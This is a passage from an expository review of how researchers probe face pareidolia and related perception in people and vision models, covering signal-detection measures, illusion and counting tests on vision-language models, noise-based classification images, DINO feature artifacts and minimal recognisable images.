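which is negative for a viewer that leans towards "human". *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses the same two formulas to score models on whether two photographs show the same animal. On its scale, a $d'$ of 0 means no discrimination, and a $d'$ of 1 corresponds to 69% accuracy for an unbiased viewer.

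Chen and colleagues do not calculate $d'$, but it follows from their published rates. These are the values for regions against shuffled tiles under the main wording:

| Model | $z(H)$ | $z(F)$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.23 | −0.67 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.03 | 0.23 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| SmolVLM | −1.67 | −2.81 | 1.14 | 2.24 |

By this measure, SmolVLM separates face-like regions from shuffled ones at least as well as LLaVA-1.5 does. It gives far fewer "human" answers because its criterion is much stricter. Both values measure only how strongly a model's answer depends on whatever shuffling removes. They don't measure accuracy, because the annotators thought none of these faces looked human.

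SmolVLM's $d'$ is sensitive to single answers, because the model answered "human" for 19 of the 400 regions but only one of the 400 shuffled images. With two such answers for shuffled images, $d'$ would be 0.9, and with none, $z(F)$ would be infinite. The usual correction, which *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* also applies, replaces each rate $x/n$ with $(x+0.5)/(n+1)$ and gives SmolVLM a $d'$ of 1.0.

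The assumption of equal spread may also be wrong. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) estimated the ratio of the two spreads for several language models and reported values between 0.52 and 0.84, whereas equal spreads would give 1. When the spreads differ, $d'$ changes with the criterion even if the underlying evidence stays the same. SmolVLM and LLaVA-1.5 have very different criteria, so the order of their $d'$ values is not very reliable. The contrast between LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL is more reliable because their criteria are close together.

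*Represented but misread* (2026) found that attempts to manipulate response bias in language models judging texts moved the criterion but left sensitivity about the same. It concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and the prompt together. For LLaVA-1.5, rewording the question also changed sensitivity. Its $d'$ against shuffled tiles was about 0.35 with names only and 0.90 with descriptions, so the wording seems to have altered what the model was judging as well as how readily it answered "human".

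### What else a control removes

Each control removes more than the face. A background crop usually shows different objects, and a plain patch has none. Shuffled tiles keep the colours and fine textures but break up every large shape in the region and add a grid of hard edges. *Express detection of visual objects by primate superior colliculus neurons*, a study of cells in a visual area of the midbrain, checked for the effect of such edges by drawing a grid over intact objects.

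Chen and colleagues ran the same check on CLIP. Under the main wording, grid lines over an intact region raised the rate at which the smaller CLIP model answered "human" from 18.8% to 71.8%, compared with 86.0% for shuffled tiles. Added edges therefore strongly affect its answer, but they aren't necessary for a high rate, because heavy blurring and phase scrambling, which adds no edges, also produced rates of 84% to 98% in both CLIP models.

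The grid control casts more doubt on the selectivity that CLIP gained from four texts per category. With those texts, the smaller CLIP answered "human" for 36.2% of intact regions, 22.0% of shuffled regions and 21.0% of intact regions under a grid. The larger CLIP's rates were 35.5%, 19.8% and 21.5%. The grid lowered the rate about as much as shuffling did, so the added edges alone could explain the apparent preference for intact faces. The larger CLIP also answered "human" more often for phase-scrambled regions (58%) than for intact ones. Chen and colleagues did not run these extra controls on LLaVA-1.5, whose preference for intact regions is the most striking.

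Shuffling changes the response to any picture, so Sharma and colleagues, whose work on macaque face cells the previous section described, compared shuffled illusory faces with shuffled pictures of matching objects. The cells still showed a preference for the illusory faces, but it was weaker than for intact ones. The same comparison in a network would cancel the general effect of added edges.

Romagnano, Sokolov and colleagues (2022), in *Face pareidolia in male schizophrenia*, consider turning a picture upside down a proper control because it keeps the same edges and parts. Healthy men in their study reported a face in 63% of upright pictures and 32% of inverted ones. *Face pareidolia in the brain* found that inversion reduced face reports by almost 50% in men but only 25% in women, relative to upright pictures. People evidently still see some of the faces upside down, so a model with a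 human-like response should report fewer faces in inverted pictures but still report some.

Romagnano and colleagues also show why it helps to separate sensitivity from bias in people. Men with schizophrenia reported fewer faces in upright pictures than healthy men did (51% against 63%), which could mean that they saw fewer or were more cautious about reporting them. Their $d'$ was lower (0.31 against 0.93) and their criterion did not differ significantly, which points to a difference in sensitivity.

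A network trained on upright photographs may do worse on anything upside down, so a test with inverted faces also needs inverted objects. Zhao and colleagues tested five object-trained networks on both. All five classified inverted real faces less accurately than upright ones, but only one was also less accurate on inverted objects.

Mooney faces test more directly whether a viewer relies on the whole arrangement. They are black-and-white images in which the patches together form a face, although hardly any patch looks like an eye or a nose by itself. In *Stimulus-Specific Individual Differences in Holistic Perception of Mooney Faces*, Canas-Bajo and Whitney (2020) showed 30 people a Mooney face beside a scrambled version and asked them to pick the face. The participants chose correctly 90% of the time when the faces were upright and 74% when they were inverted (chance was 50%). But people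 could recognise individual features from the outlines in some of the faces, and they differed consistently in which faces they found harder when inverted. Each set of Mooney faces therefore needs to be tested on people before it is used to test a network.

Krútilová made new Mooney images for *Faces from Fragments* so that none could have been in any model's training data, and showed them to 20 people and several models. The table shows the percentage of "face" responses.

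| Viewer | Upright faces | Inverted faces | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.4 | 73.2 | 2.6 |
| CLIP | 100 | 38.5 | 0 |
| Gemini, asked "face or no face" | 100 | 100 | 25.0 |
| Gemini, asked for a description | 100 | 76.9 | 12.5 |
| Face detectors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, showed no inversion effect when the question mentioned faces, but an effect about as large as in humans when it didn't. The direct question also produced more false alarms on objects, which suggests that it lowered the model's criterion for reporting a face. But the test used only 13 faces and eight objects, so the 25% represents two objects. We can't tell from the detectors' zeros whether they are sensitive to arrangement, because inversion can't reduce a response that never occurred.

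### Models that answer from expectation

The six models in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* are small enough to run on a laptop, and most are old by late 2026. Newer models are harder to test because they were trained on a lot of text about well-known images. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) altered ten famous illusions so that they were no longer illusions, for example by drawing the two lines of the Müller-Lyer figure (the one with arrowheads at the ends) at plainly different lengths. The leading models of the time still treated most of the altered pictures as illusions, and nearly all of them when the prompt called the picture a visual illusion.

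Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, applied stricter controls to two current models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. He did not test faces, but his design is close to that of Chen and colleagues. He made new drawings of 25 illusions. For each illusion, he also made a reversed version, in which the misleading elements favour the opposite answer or take another form, and a control without those elements. He asked about every picture in eight ways, including a neutral question, a question that first states a falsehood and a question that first states the true answer.

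When asked which line *is* longer, or the equivalent question for other figures, the models gave the illusory answer 0.4% to 13% of the time, depending on the model and on whether it could reason before answering. They gave it 71% to 89% of the time when asked which *looks* longer, even straight after reading that the lines were equal. To rule out a preference for answers such as "top", Watanabe counted how many of the answers that named a side named the illusory one. A fixed preference for one side would score 50%, because the reversed drawings switch the sides. Sonnet with reasoning scored 85%, so its answers followed the drawing. Haiku without reasoning scored 55%, close to chance.

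For five figures, at least one model gave the illusory answer almost as often for control pictures without the illusion as for pictures with it. One of these figures is the Kanizsa triangle, in which three notched discs create the impression of a triangle that isn't drawn. The models reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of control pictures with the notches facing outwards. They were apparently recognising the figure and giving its usual answer.

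A model can recognize an illusion and also respond to the drawing itself. For the "rotating snakes" illusion, all the models reported rotation in more than 90% of the controls, which people do not see moving. Yet when Sonnet with reasoning gave a direction of rotation, 99% of its answers matched the direction that the shading predicts. Watanabe cautions that his data cannot distinguish a human-like illusion from knowledge of how people describe such drawings.

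Expectation also affects answers about everyday objects. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as a dog with five legs or a shoe logo with an extra stripe. The models counted correctly in all the unaltered pictures but in only 17% of the altered ones. About three quarters of their answers on the altered pictures matched what prior knowledge would suggest. Newer models do better on that test, but the problem remains. *SABRE* (2026) reports 60.3% accuracy for Gemini 3.5 Flash on Vo and colleagues' pictures and 22.3% on its own new set.

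In *CounterCount* (2026), Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues paired 554 edited pictures with their originals and tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the originals to 49.5% on the edited pictures, while people's fell from 98.9% to 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on the edited pictures, the models gave the usual number, a pattern that ordinary miscounting would not produce.

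The picture itself seems to trigger the expectation, since replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, while blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Warning the models that some images were altered raised it by the same amount, and letting four of them reason before answering raised it by 3.8 points. Alzahrani and colleagues left out yes-or-no questions because models tend to answer "yes".

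The most extreme control is to send no picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, as Qwen2-VL did with its imaginary person. On six standard tests of visual understanding, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Performance dropped when the prompt stated that there was no image and asked for a guess, so the prompt's wording affects the results here too.

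Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace this behaviour to training. The usual loss function penalises a model for giving the correct answer $A$ a low probability. The best model that uses both the question $Q$ and the image $V$ has an average loss of $H(A \mid Q, V)$, which is the uncertainty about the answer that remains given both. The best model that ignores the image has a loss of $H(A \mid Q)$. The difference,

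$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If most questions give away their answers, this is small, and training puts little pressure on the model to use the image. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the loss leaves the answers to them open, as it did for cows on beaches.

Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models to compare right and wrong images for a question, and then to decline when the image was blank or did not fit. The rate of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. A model that declined more often on every image would also show this drop, so they measured how often the trained models declined valid images. For one model, trained four times from different random starting points, that rate ranged from 3.5% to 25%. Most of the remaining unsupported answers came from wrong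 images of the right kind, such as a different chest X-ray from the one in question.

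## Averaging noise to recover what a classifier looks for

Sending no picture can show that a model answers from expectation, but it doesn't show what the expected thing looks like. Random noise can. If a viewer searches for a letter in thousands of images of random dots, some images will by chance resemble the letter slightly more than others do. The images that receive a "yes" should then share a faint pattern, too weak to see in any one of them but visible in their average. The procedure has four steps:

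1. Generate thousands of images of white noise, in which every pixel has its own random brightness.
2. Ask whether each image contains a target, such as the letter S, although none does.
3. Average the images that received "yes", pixel by pixel, and do the same for those that received "no".
4. Subtract the "no" average from the "yes" average.

The result, called a classification image, estimates the viewer's template, which is the pattern the viewer supposedly compares with each image. Extra brightness made a "yes" more likely where the classification image is bright and less likely where it is dark. This method uses people's reports to reconstruct what they were looking for, whereas Hamilton and colleagues' filtered-noise experiment counted how many faces people reported.

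### An S that was never there

Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, applied the method to human memory. Their observers firmly believed that they saw the letter S in one experiment and a smile on a face in another. For the S, three observers each judged 20,000 random images over two weeks, according to Compton, Roop and colleagues (2022), in *Stimulus whitening improves the efficiency of reverse correlation*. ("Reverse correlation" is another name for the method.)

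A recognisable S emerged from each observer's answers (Roop, Parrell and Lammert, 2023, *A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation*). Gosselin and Schyns had smoothed the images, which removes speckle but, as Roop and colleagues point out, assumes the template has no fine detail. Gosselin and Schyns also recovered an image from the smile experiment, but this is weaker evidence that the viewer supplied the whole pattern, because only the S experiment used nothing but noise (Rieth, Lee and colleagues, 2011, *Faces in the mist*).

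An observer who pressed the keys at random would not produce an S, because the "yes" and "no" averages would both be uniform grey, and so would their difference. The website cogsci.nl makes this point about a later experiment by Smith, Gosselin and Schyns (2012), in which faint outlines of faces emerged from individual participants' answers.

### Why averaging recovers a linear rule

Let $n$ be the list of pixel values in a noise image. Each value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 (mid-grey) and standard deviation $s$. Suppose the viewer has a template $w$, with one weight per pixel, and answers "yes" when the weighted sum $w \cdot n$ is above 0. This is the usual model of an observer, although Roop and colleagues add random error to the sum.

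Now split each noise image into two parts. With $u = w/|w|$, the template scaled to length 1,

$$n = (u \cdot n)\,u + r,$$

where $r$ is everything in the image that is unrelated to the template. In white noise with normally distributed pixels, $r$ is statistically independent of $u \cdot n$. The answer depends only on the sign of $u \cdot n$, so $r$ averages to zero among the "yes" images and among the "no" images.

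That leaves $u \cdot n$, which is itself normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The average of the positive half of such a distribution is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, and the average of the negative half is $-s\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The difference between the two average images is therefore

$$\bar n_{\text{yes}} - \bar n_{\text{no}} = 2s\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{w}{|w|}.$$

The classification image matches the template $w$ except for its scale, which the method cannot recover because doubling every weight would not change any answer.

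This result holds for an unlimited number of images. With $N$ images, half of them "yes", chance variation gives each pixel of the difference an error of about $2s/\sqrt{N}$. If the image has $p$ pixels, the template contributes about $2s\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sqrt{p}$ to a typical one, so the ratio of template to error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2N}{\pi p}}.$$

For a perfectly consistent viewer and an image of 50 by 50 pixels, 20,000 answers give a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.3, while 480 answers give 0.35, at which noise would hide the template. Human observers are inconsistent and need even more answers, so such experiments take weeks and usually have very few participants.

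Researchers can run fewer trials by building a guess about the template into the experiment, for instance by adding noise to a picture of a real face. Compton and colleagues warn that this guess directly influences the estimate, and biases it if wrong. Their alternative is to remove chance correlations between the noise images beforehand, which requires no guess about the target.

### Pressure to say "yes"

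Observers may say "yes" simply because the experimenter expects them to. Rieth and colleagues told students to report a face or letter about half the time, and the students did so on 32% to 36% of trials that contained only noise. Salge, Pollmann and Reeder (2020) suggest in *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness* that some people may feel pressured by such instructions and lower their criterion for saying "yes". In an earlier experiment they cite, participants' rates of "yes" answers ranged from about 8% to more than 50%.

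Salge and colleagues tested this by telling a second group to report a face only if they had the impression that one had really appeared. The evidence that the instruction reduced "yes" answers was weak, because the data were only 1.7 times as probable if it made a difference as if it did not.

The derivation above shows what a shift in criterion would do to the classification image. Suppose that the viewer answers "yes" when $u \cdot n$ exceeds $ts$ instead of 0. If $P$ is the resulting share of "yes" answers and $\varphi(t)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $t$, the difference of averages becomes

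$$s\,\frac{\varphi(t)}{P(1-P)}\;\frac{w}{|w|}.$$

Only the coefficient of $s$ changes, from $1.60$ when half the answers are "yes" to $1.63$ when 34% are. A viewer who says "yes" too readily still produces the same pattern, and random answers on some trials only make it fainter. The objection therefore casts little doubt on the recovered S, but more on the claim that observers really saw an S, because people who merely guessed "yes" whenever the noise looked slightly more S-like could produce the same image.

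A change of strategy is more serious than a change of criterion because it can alter which images receive a "yes". Laflamme and Enns (2019), in *Superstitious Perception*, asked people to look for a target in white noise either actively or passively. False alarms correlated with the evidence for the target in the noise only when people looked passively. Laflamme and Enns suggest that active searchers can ignore the noise and answer from what they have in mind. If so, averaging the noise would recover little of the template, however vivid it was. Rieth and colleagues worry instead that people who know the exact target may adopt a search strategy tailored to it. The template would then describe how they solved this task rather than how they normally recognise an S.

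### Rules that the average misses

The derivation assumed a linear rule, in which each pixel counts for or against "yes" regardless of the others. A viewer might instead look at two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and answer "yes" when they have the same sign, meaning both are brighter than mid-grey or both darker. Every "yes" image $(a, b)$ then has an equally probable "yes" counterpart $(-a, -b)$, and the two cancel in the average. The "no" images cancel in the same way. The classification image is therefore blank, even though the two pixels completely determine the answer.

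The covariance of the pixels does expose the rule. Because both pixels average zero, their covariance is simply the average of $ab$. Among the "yes" images, $ab$ is always positive, and its average is

$$\left(s\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\right)^2 = \frac{2s^2}{\pi} \approx 0.64\,s^2.$$

Among the "no" images, the covariance of the two pixels is $-0.64\,s^2$, and over all the images it is 0. So an experimenter who compared covariances would find that these two pixels matter jointly.

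*Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, by Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, describes the limits of both techniques for studying nerve cells, where a "yes" is an electrical spike. Averaging can recover one template. Comparing covariances can recover a set of several patterns that the response depends on, but the experimenter still has to measure how the response varies with them. Both techniques are guaranteed to work only if the inputs follow a normal distribution, which photographs do not.

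An ordinary detector, such as one for a line that may be either darker or lighter than its surroundings, can follow a rule like the same-sign rule and also produce a blank average. The average also fails when the target can appear in different places, because it then blends many shifted copies of the template. This seems to have happened to Rieth and colleagues, who showed 480 noise images made of dark blobs to hundreds of students and pooled the answers. The classification image for faces contained scattered dark patches, more of them on the left, and no recognisable face. When the researchers drew a face-sized oval on every image, a pattern of eyes, nose and mouth emerged. The oval probably helped people look for a face in the same place, so that their templates lined up. But it also supplied part of a face, so this is a less pure test than the search for an S.

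### Digit templates from a million noise images

A network can judge a million noise images in minutes. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, took advantage of this in an early application of the method to deep networks. They trained a small CNN on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels, until it labelled 99.2% of test digits correctly. They then gave it a million white-noise images and averaged the ones that it assigned to each digit. (Subtracting the average of the remaining images would have changed only the contrast and overall brightness, since all the noise together averages to uniform grey.)

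The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as those digits, and the first hints of them appeared after about 10,000 images. The CNN had a strong response bias, labelling most of the noise "8", but the average for 8 was not convincing. When Borji and Lin fed the ten averages back to the CNN, it classified all of them correctly except the 8, which it labelled "2".

Borji and Lin also tested whether the method could detect a shortcut they had planted. They added a small x to the top left corner of half the zeros in the training data and labelled those zeros "1". The resulting CNN was nearly perfect on ordinary digits but classified every zero with an x as a "1". The noise averages showed strong activity in that corner. This is good evidence that the method can find an unintended feature, because the experimenters knew the right answer. But the test was easy, because the x was always in the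 same place, which suits a method that averages pixel by pixel.

The method did less well on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, such as frogs, birds and trucks. A million noise images produced no recognisable templates for a CNN trained on it. Borji and Lin suggest this may be because the objects in CIFAR-10 are less consistently aligned than the digits in MNIST. That would fit the scattered patches in the face experiment.

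Networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photograph, assigned no noise images to many of the categories, so those had nothing to average. Borji and Lin used noise with some of the structure of natural images instead of white noise, but ResNet152 still assigned none of a million images to 564 of the categories, and GoogLeNet assigned all million to the same one. Templates from ResNet152 classified 0.18% of photographs correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

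More images might fill some of the empty categories. The test may also have been unfair, because the noise images were only 32 by 32 pixels and the networks were trained on 224 by 224 images. A network that never assigned a label to noise may still have learned the concept, because noise is so unlike its training images.

### Judging a template by its looks

Borji and Lin's own measurements give reason to doubt their suggestion that CNNs perhaps extract features in the same way as human vision. They base the suggestion on the templates looking like digits, so they are judging a classification image by whether a person can recognise the target in it.

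Borji and Lin repeated the experiment with logistic regression, a much simpler classifier that has one weight per pixel for each digit and picks the digit with the highest weighted sum. It labelled 92.5% of test digits correctly, but its noise averages did not look like digits. They then used each set of templates as a classifier. They multiplied every test digit by each of the ten templates, pixel by pixel, and chose the template with the largest total.

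| Templates | Test digits labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Noise averages from the CNN | 25.8% |
| Noise averages from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Average training image of each digit | 63.1% |
| Weights of the logistic regression | 83.8% |
| Guessing | 10% |

The templates that looked less like digits were nearly twice as accurate. This can happen because a classifier has to tell digits apart, which can require a different pattern from the one that depicts them best. A 3 and an 8, for example, differ mainly on the left, where the 8 closes its loops. Weights concentrated there would separate the two well but might resemble neither digit.

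A classification image is supposed to describe the network's rule, so the best test of a template is whether it predicts the network's answers to new images, rather than how accurately it classifies digits. For the CNN, the two measures give nearly the same result. The CNN was right on 99.2% of test digits and the recognisable templates on 25.8%, so the templates can have agreed with the CNN on only 25% to 26.6%. They therefore failed to predict about three quarters of its answers. By the same reasoning, the logistic regression templates agreed with their own classifier on somewhere between 40% and 55% of digits.

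Another test is to add the template to an image and see whether the label changes. Borji and Lin blended test digits with a template in a ratio of one to four. The CNN then gave the template's label 21% of the time, compared with 99% when the average training image of the digit replaced the template. So the noise averages captured only a small part of what influences the CNN.

The logistic regression templates also fall well short of the 83.8% that the classifier's actual weights achieve, even though the classifier is linear. The derivation covered a choice between two answers, but this classifier chooses among ten. It labels an image "3" only if the score for 3 is higher than the other nine scores, so the average for 3 mixes the weights for 3 with the weights for the other labels. Labels that the classifier rarely assigns also have noisier averages.

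A template's appearance can also mislead when the noise contains traces of the target. Borji and Lin trained generators to produce images with faint traces of digits, and about 100 of these images were enough to produce recognisable templates. But if the images contain faint 3s and the network labels them correctly, their average will look like a 3 whatever rule the network uses. For CIFAR-10, noise with natural structure produced templates that looked more like their categories than those from white noise did, but classified slightly less accurately (21.7% against 23.7%).

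Comparing templates between people and networks runs into the same difficulty. Laflamme (2017), in *Superstitious perception in humans and convolutional neural networks*, found that AlexNet, an early CNN, produced classification images similar to those of people. Its responses were closer to those of people who looked passively than to those of people who searched actively. Adjusting the network's rate of "yes" responses did not reproduce the difference between the two human strategies. Comparing responses is more informative than comparing images because it shows the conditions under which the network stops resembling people. Laflamme and Enns also report that rounding AlexNet's weights to four decimal places made the classification images noticeably less clear but left their other analyses unchanged. A template can therefore look worse without any important change in the behaviour it summarises.

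### Patterns that some networks impose on all noise

White noise can also expose structure in a network trained without human labels. Lin and colleagues gave it to vision transformers trained by self-supervision, in which the training task comes from the images themselves. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and computes a long list of numbers, called features, for each patch. White noise has no spatial structure, and the patches do not overlap, so neighbouring patches should have no more in common than distant ones. Any greater similarity between the features of neighbouring patches therefore comes from the network.

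To test this, Lin and colleagues found the directions in which the features varied most from patch to patch. A direction here is a weighted combination of the features, and it gives each patch a single value, $c$. Laid out on the grid of patches, these values form a map. They measured how smooth each map was with a statistic called Moran's $I$:

$$I = \frac{N}{W}\,\frac{\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\,c_a c_b}{\sum_a c_a^2}.$$

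Here $N$ is the number of patches, $w_{ab}$ is 1 if patches $a$ and $b$ share an edge and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of all $w_{ab}$. The numerator is large when neighbours have similar values, so $I$ is near 1 for a smooth map and near 0 for a random one. They counted a direction as coherent if $I$ was at least $3/\sqrt{N}$ above the value expected by chance. For a grid of 28 by 28 patches, this threshold is about 0.11.

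All eight models had some coherent directions, but the patterns differed greatly in strength. The original DINO network (2021) had only weak gradients amid the noise. In the medium-sized version of its successor DINOv3, the leading directions formed smooth waves across the whole image, with $I$ between 0.96 and 1.

A second measure, the recurrence index, shows how much of the response is the same for every noise image. Lin and colleagues ran eight noise images through each network, subtracted the average over patches from each response, and averaged the results within two groups of four. They multiplied the two averages element by element, summed the products, and divided the sum by the average strength of a single response. Anything specific to one noise image tends to cancel. An index of 1 means the response never changes, and 0 means nothing recurs.

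These patterns also affect ordinary photographs. In the medium-sized DINOv2, the 8% of directions that were coherent on noise accounted for 53% of the variation between patches in photographs. The corresponding figures for DINOv3 were 2% and 65%. When a program finds objects by grouping patches with similar features, the groups therefore follow the network's own pattern more than the objects. With DINOv3, one such program drew the same box on each of 50 different noise images.

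The repair shrinks each coherent direction until it varies no more on noise than a typical other direction does. This requires one noise image and no further training. The table gives results for the medium-sized models. Object discovery is the percentage of photographs in which the program's box matched a real object.

| Model | Recurrence index | Object discovery | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
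| DINO | 0.20 | 68.7 | – |
| DINOv2 | 0.75 | 47.7 | 65.4 |
| DINOv3 | 0.96 | 42.5 | 68.1 |

Shrinking the same number of random directions did not help, so the gain came from the choice of directions. Lin and colleagues also added DINOv3's pattern to the features of DINO, which then did as badly as DINOv3. But DINO did equally badly when they first shuffled the pattern across the patches, so the damage came from how much of the variation the pattern took up, not from its shape. That weakens the comparison with a person who sees a face in a cloud, because seeing the face depends on the cloud's shape.

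Lin and colleagues trace the pattern to the training task. DINO is trained only to give matching summaries to different crops of the same image. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are also trained to predict the features of hidden patches from the visible ones. Across 24 models, the recurrence index ranged from 0.48 to 0.96 in those trained with a patch-level task of this kind and from 0.08 to 0.24 in those trained without one. Because these models differ in other ways, Lin and colleagues also trained two small networks that were identical except for the patch-level task. A large gap in the index appeared within 10 passes through the data and persisted. When they removed the task from a network that already had a strong pattern, the pattern faded.

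The link to patch-level training is therefore well supported, but the explanation for it is less certain. Lin and colleagues propose that predicting hidden patches teaches a network strong expectations about what a patch contains, which appear when the input contains no evidence. Smooth waves across an image could equally encode each patch's position. An existing method that removes directions that predict a patch's position raised DINOv3's object discovery score to 56.0, about half the gain from the repair, but raised DINOv2's only to 49.6. Position may therefore explain much of the pattern in DINOv3 but little of it in DINOv2.

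Whatever its origin, this pattern is not a template for a concept, and Lin and colleagues call it pareidolia "of another kind". A classification image is made by sorting the noise by the viewer's answers and subtracting the "no" average, which removes anything common to all the images. The recurrence index measures this common part. A simple classifier trained on DINOv3's features to sort photographs into 1,000 categories was 77.2% accurate both before and after the repair. To recover a template for "face" from such a network, an experimenter would first have to train an output to detect faces, then average the noise according to its responses.

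## The smallest input that still triggers the concept

Noise experiments start with images that contain no target and look for ones that happen to contain a trace of it. Researchers can also start with a picture that a viewer recognises and remove parts until recognition fails. A minimal stimulus is an input that still triggers the label but would stop triggering it if reduced any further. It shows how little the viewer needs, and people can judge whether they would recognise the target from what remains.

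### Sufficient and necessary evidence

Evidence is sufficient for a label if the viewer gives the label on that evidence alone, and necessary if the viewer never gives the label without it. *Object Recognition in Mental Representations* uses the example of a hammer. A wooden handle alone would probably not bring a hammer to mind, but a metal head without its handle would. If so, the head is both sufficient and necessary, and the handle is neither.

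Many objects have more than one cue that is enough to trigger the label. Suppose a network outputs "cow" when it detects either horns or an udder, and a photograph shows both. Removing either cue leaves the other, so the label stays the same. An experimenter who removes each cue separately will conclude that neither matters. One who looks for a minimal stimulus will find the horns or the udder, depending on which they remove first, and may report it as the only feature that triggers the label. If the network required both cues, the photograph's only minimal stimulus would contain both.

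A part of an image is necessary only if it belongs to every minimal sufficient subset, so finding one such subset cannot show that its parts are necessary. Occlusion maps, like those Gupta and Dobs made for illusory faces, are made by covering one patch at a time, so they can miss a cue when another part of the image can substitute for it.

It can also be unclear which property of a minimal stimulus triggers the response. Even newborns, for example, prefer face-like patterns as simple as three dots arranged as two eyes above a mouth. The psychologists Mark Johnson and John Morton proposed that infants are born with a rough template for this arrangement. The template contains little more than what *Does Holistic Processing Require a Large Brain?* describes as the basic layout of a face, with the eyes above the nose and the nose above the mouth. *Clive Bell’s “Significant Form” and the neurobiology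 of aesthetics* lists two rival explanations: an inborn preference for any pattern with more elements in its upper half, and very fast learning from contact with the mother. Two dots above one fit both the template and the top-heavy preference, so separating these two explanations requires a top-heavy pattern that does not look like a face.

### Random windows

In 2001, Gosselin and Schyns, who also ran the search for an S in noise described in the previous section, introduced a method called Bubbles. They covered a picture with a mask, opened a few small windows at random places and asked the viewer to classify what was visible. After many trials, they could map how much seeing each location improved the answers. Bubbles tests many subsets of the picture instead of following one path to a minimal stimulus.

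The map still does not show whether a cue is necessary. Suppose the windows reveal the horns with probability $q$ and, independently, the udder with probability $q$. The network that needs only one of the two cues always outputs "cow" when the horns are visible, and does so with probability $q$ when they are hidden, so revealing the horns raises the rate of "cow" outputs by $1-q$. The network that needs both cues outputs "cow" with probability $q$ when the horns are visible and never when they are hidden, so revealing the horns raises the rate by $q$.

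At $q = 1/2$, both networks produce the same map, although only one of them can answer "cow" without the horns. They differ in how often they answer "cow" overall (3/4 against 1/4) and in their answers when exactly one cue is visible. The experimenter has to examine the cues jointly, as with the covariances that revealed the same-sign rule in noise.

### How suddenly recognition fails

Shimon Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, searched for the smallest patches of photographs that people can recognise. They started with the whole object and made five slightly reduced versions by cropping it or lowering its resolution. They reduced a version again in the same way if at least half of its viewers recognised it. They stopped when people could recognise a patch but none of its five reduced versions. More than 15,000 people took part.

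Recognition often fell sharply after a small change to the image. In one pair from Ullman's *Minimal Images Class*, the share of viewers who recognised the object fell from 93% to 3%, and in another it fell from 88% to 14%. The paper also reports an average of 16.9 minimal patches per class of object, so people too can recognise the same thing from many different minimal stimuli.

Across the human-selected pairs, recognition fell by an average of 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for the computer models of the time. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that are critical for recognition and that these models lacked. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) disputes this because the pairs were chosen at the point where people fail. A network may recognise both patches in such a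 pair, or neither, and its drop is small in either case.

Funke and colleagues therefore ran the search on a network, BagNet-33, and used its own answers to decide where to stop. On Ullman and colleagues' photographs, the network's confidence in the correct label fell by an average of 0.99 between each minimal patch and its best-recognized reduced version. Ullman and colleagues had used the worst-recognized version, so a large drop was harder to obtain with Funke and colleagues' method.

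This removes the evidence that only people show a sharp drop, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 0.99 is a drop in a single network's confidence, while the 0.71 is a drop in the share of people who recognized the image. A network that is nearly always extremely confident will show a drop close to 1 wherever its answer changes. The minimal patches still differed between people and the network, which suggests that the two rely on different details.

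The smallest recognisable patch also depends on the viewer's experience. Casile and colleagues (2025) found that people quickly learned to recognise the reduced patches after seeing the full picture. Gruber, Ullman and Ahissar (2021), in *Oculo-retinal dynamics can explain the perception of minimal recognizable configurations*, propose that people's recognition of these patches can be explained by eye movements, which a network processing a still image does not make.

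Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, tested every square crop of given sizes in 500 photographs. They called a crop fragile if moving it by one pixel, or shrinking its sides by two pixels, changed whether the network labelled it correctly. For crops with sides a fifth as long as the photograph's shorter side, almost 8% were fragile for the network ResNet under at least one way of shrinking. About 0.4% were fragile under every way of shrinking, which is the closest equivalent to a human minimal patch. Fragile crops also occurred at much larger sizes, where people could hardly tell the original crop from the altered one.

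About half of the changes went from wrong to right, so a network can fail on a crop and then succeed when more of it is cropped away. The human search stops when people can't recognize any of the five reduced versions, on the assumption that they couldn't recognize anything smaller either. For a network, a patch that appears minimal may contain a smaller one that the network still classifies correctly.

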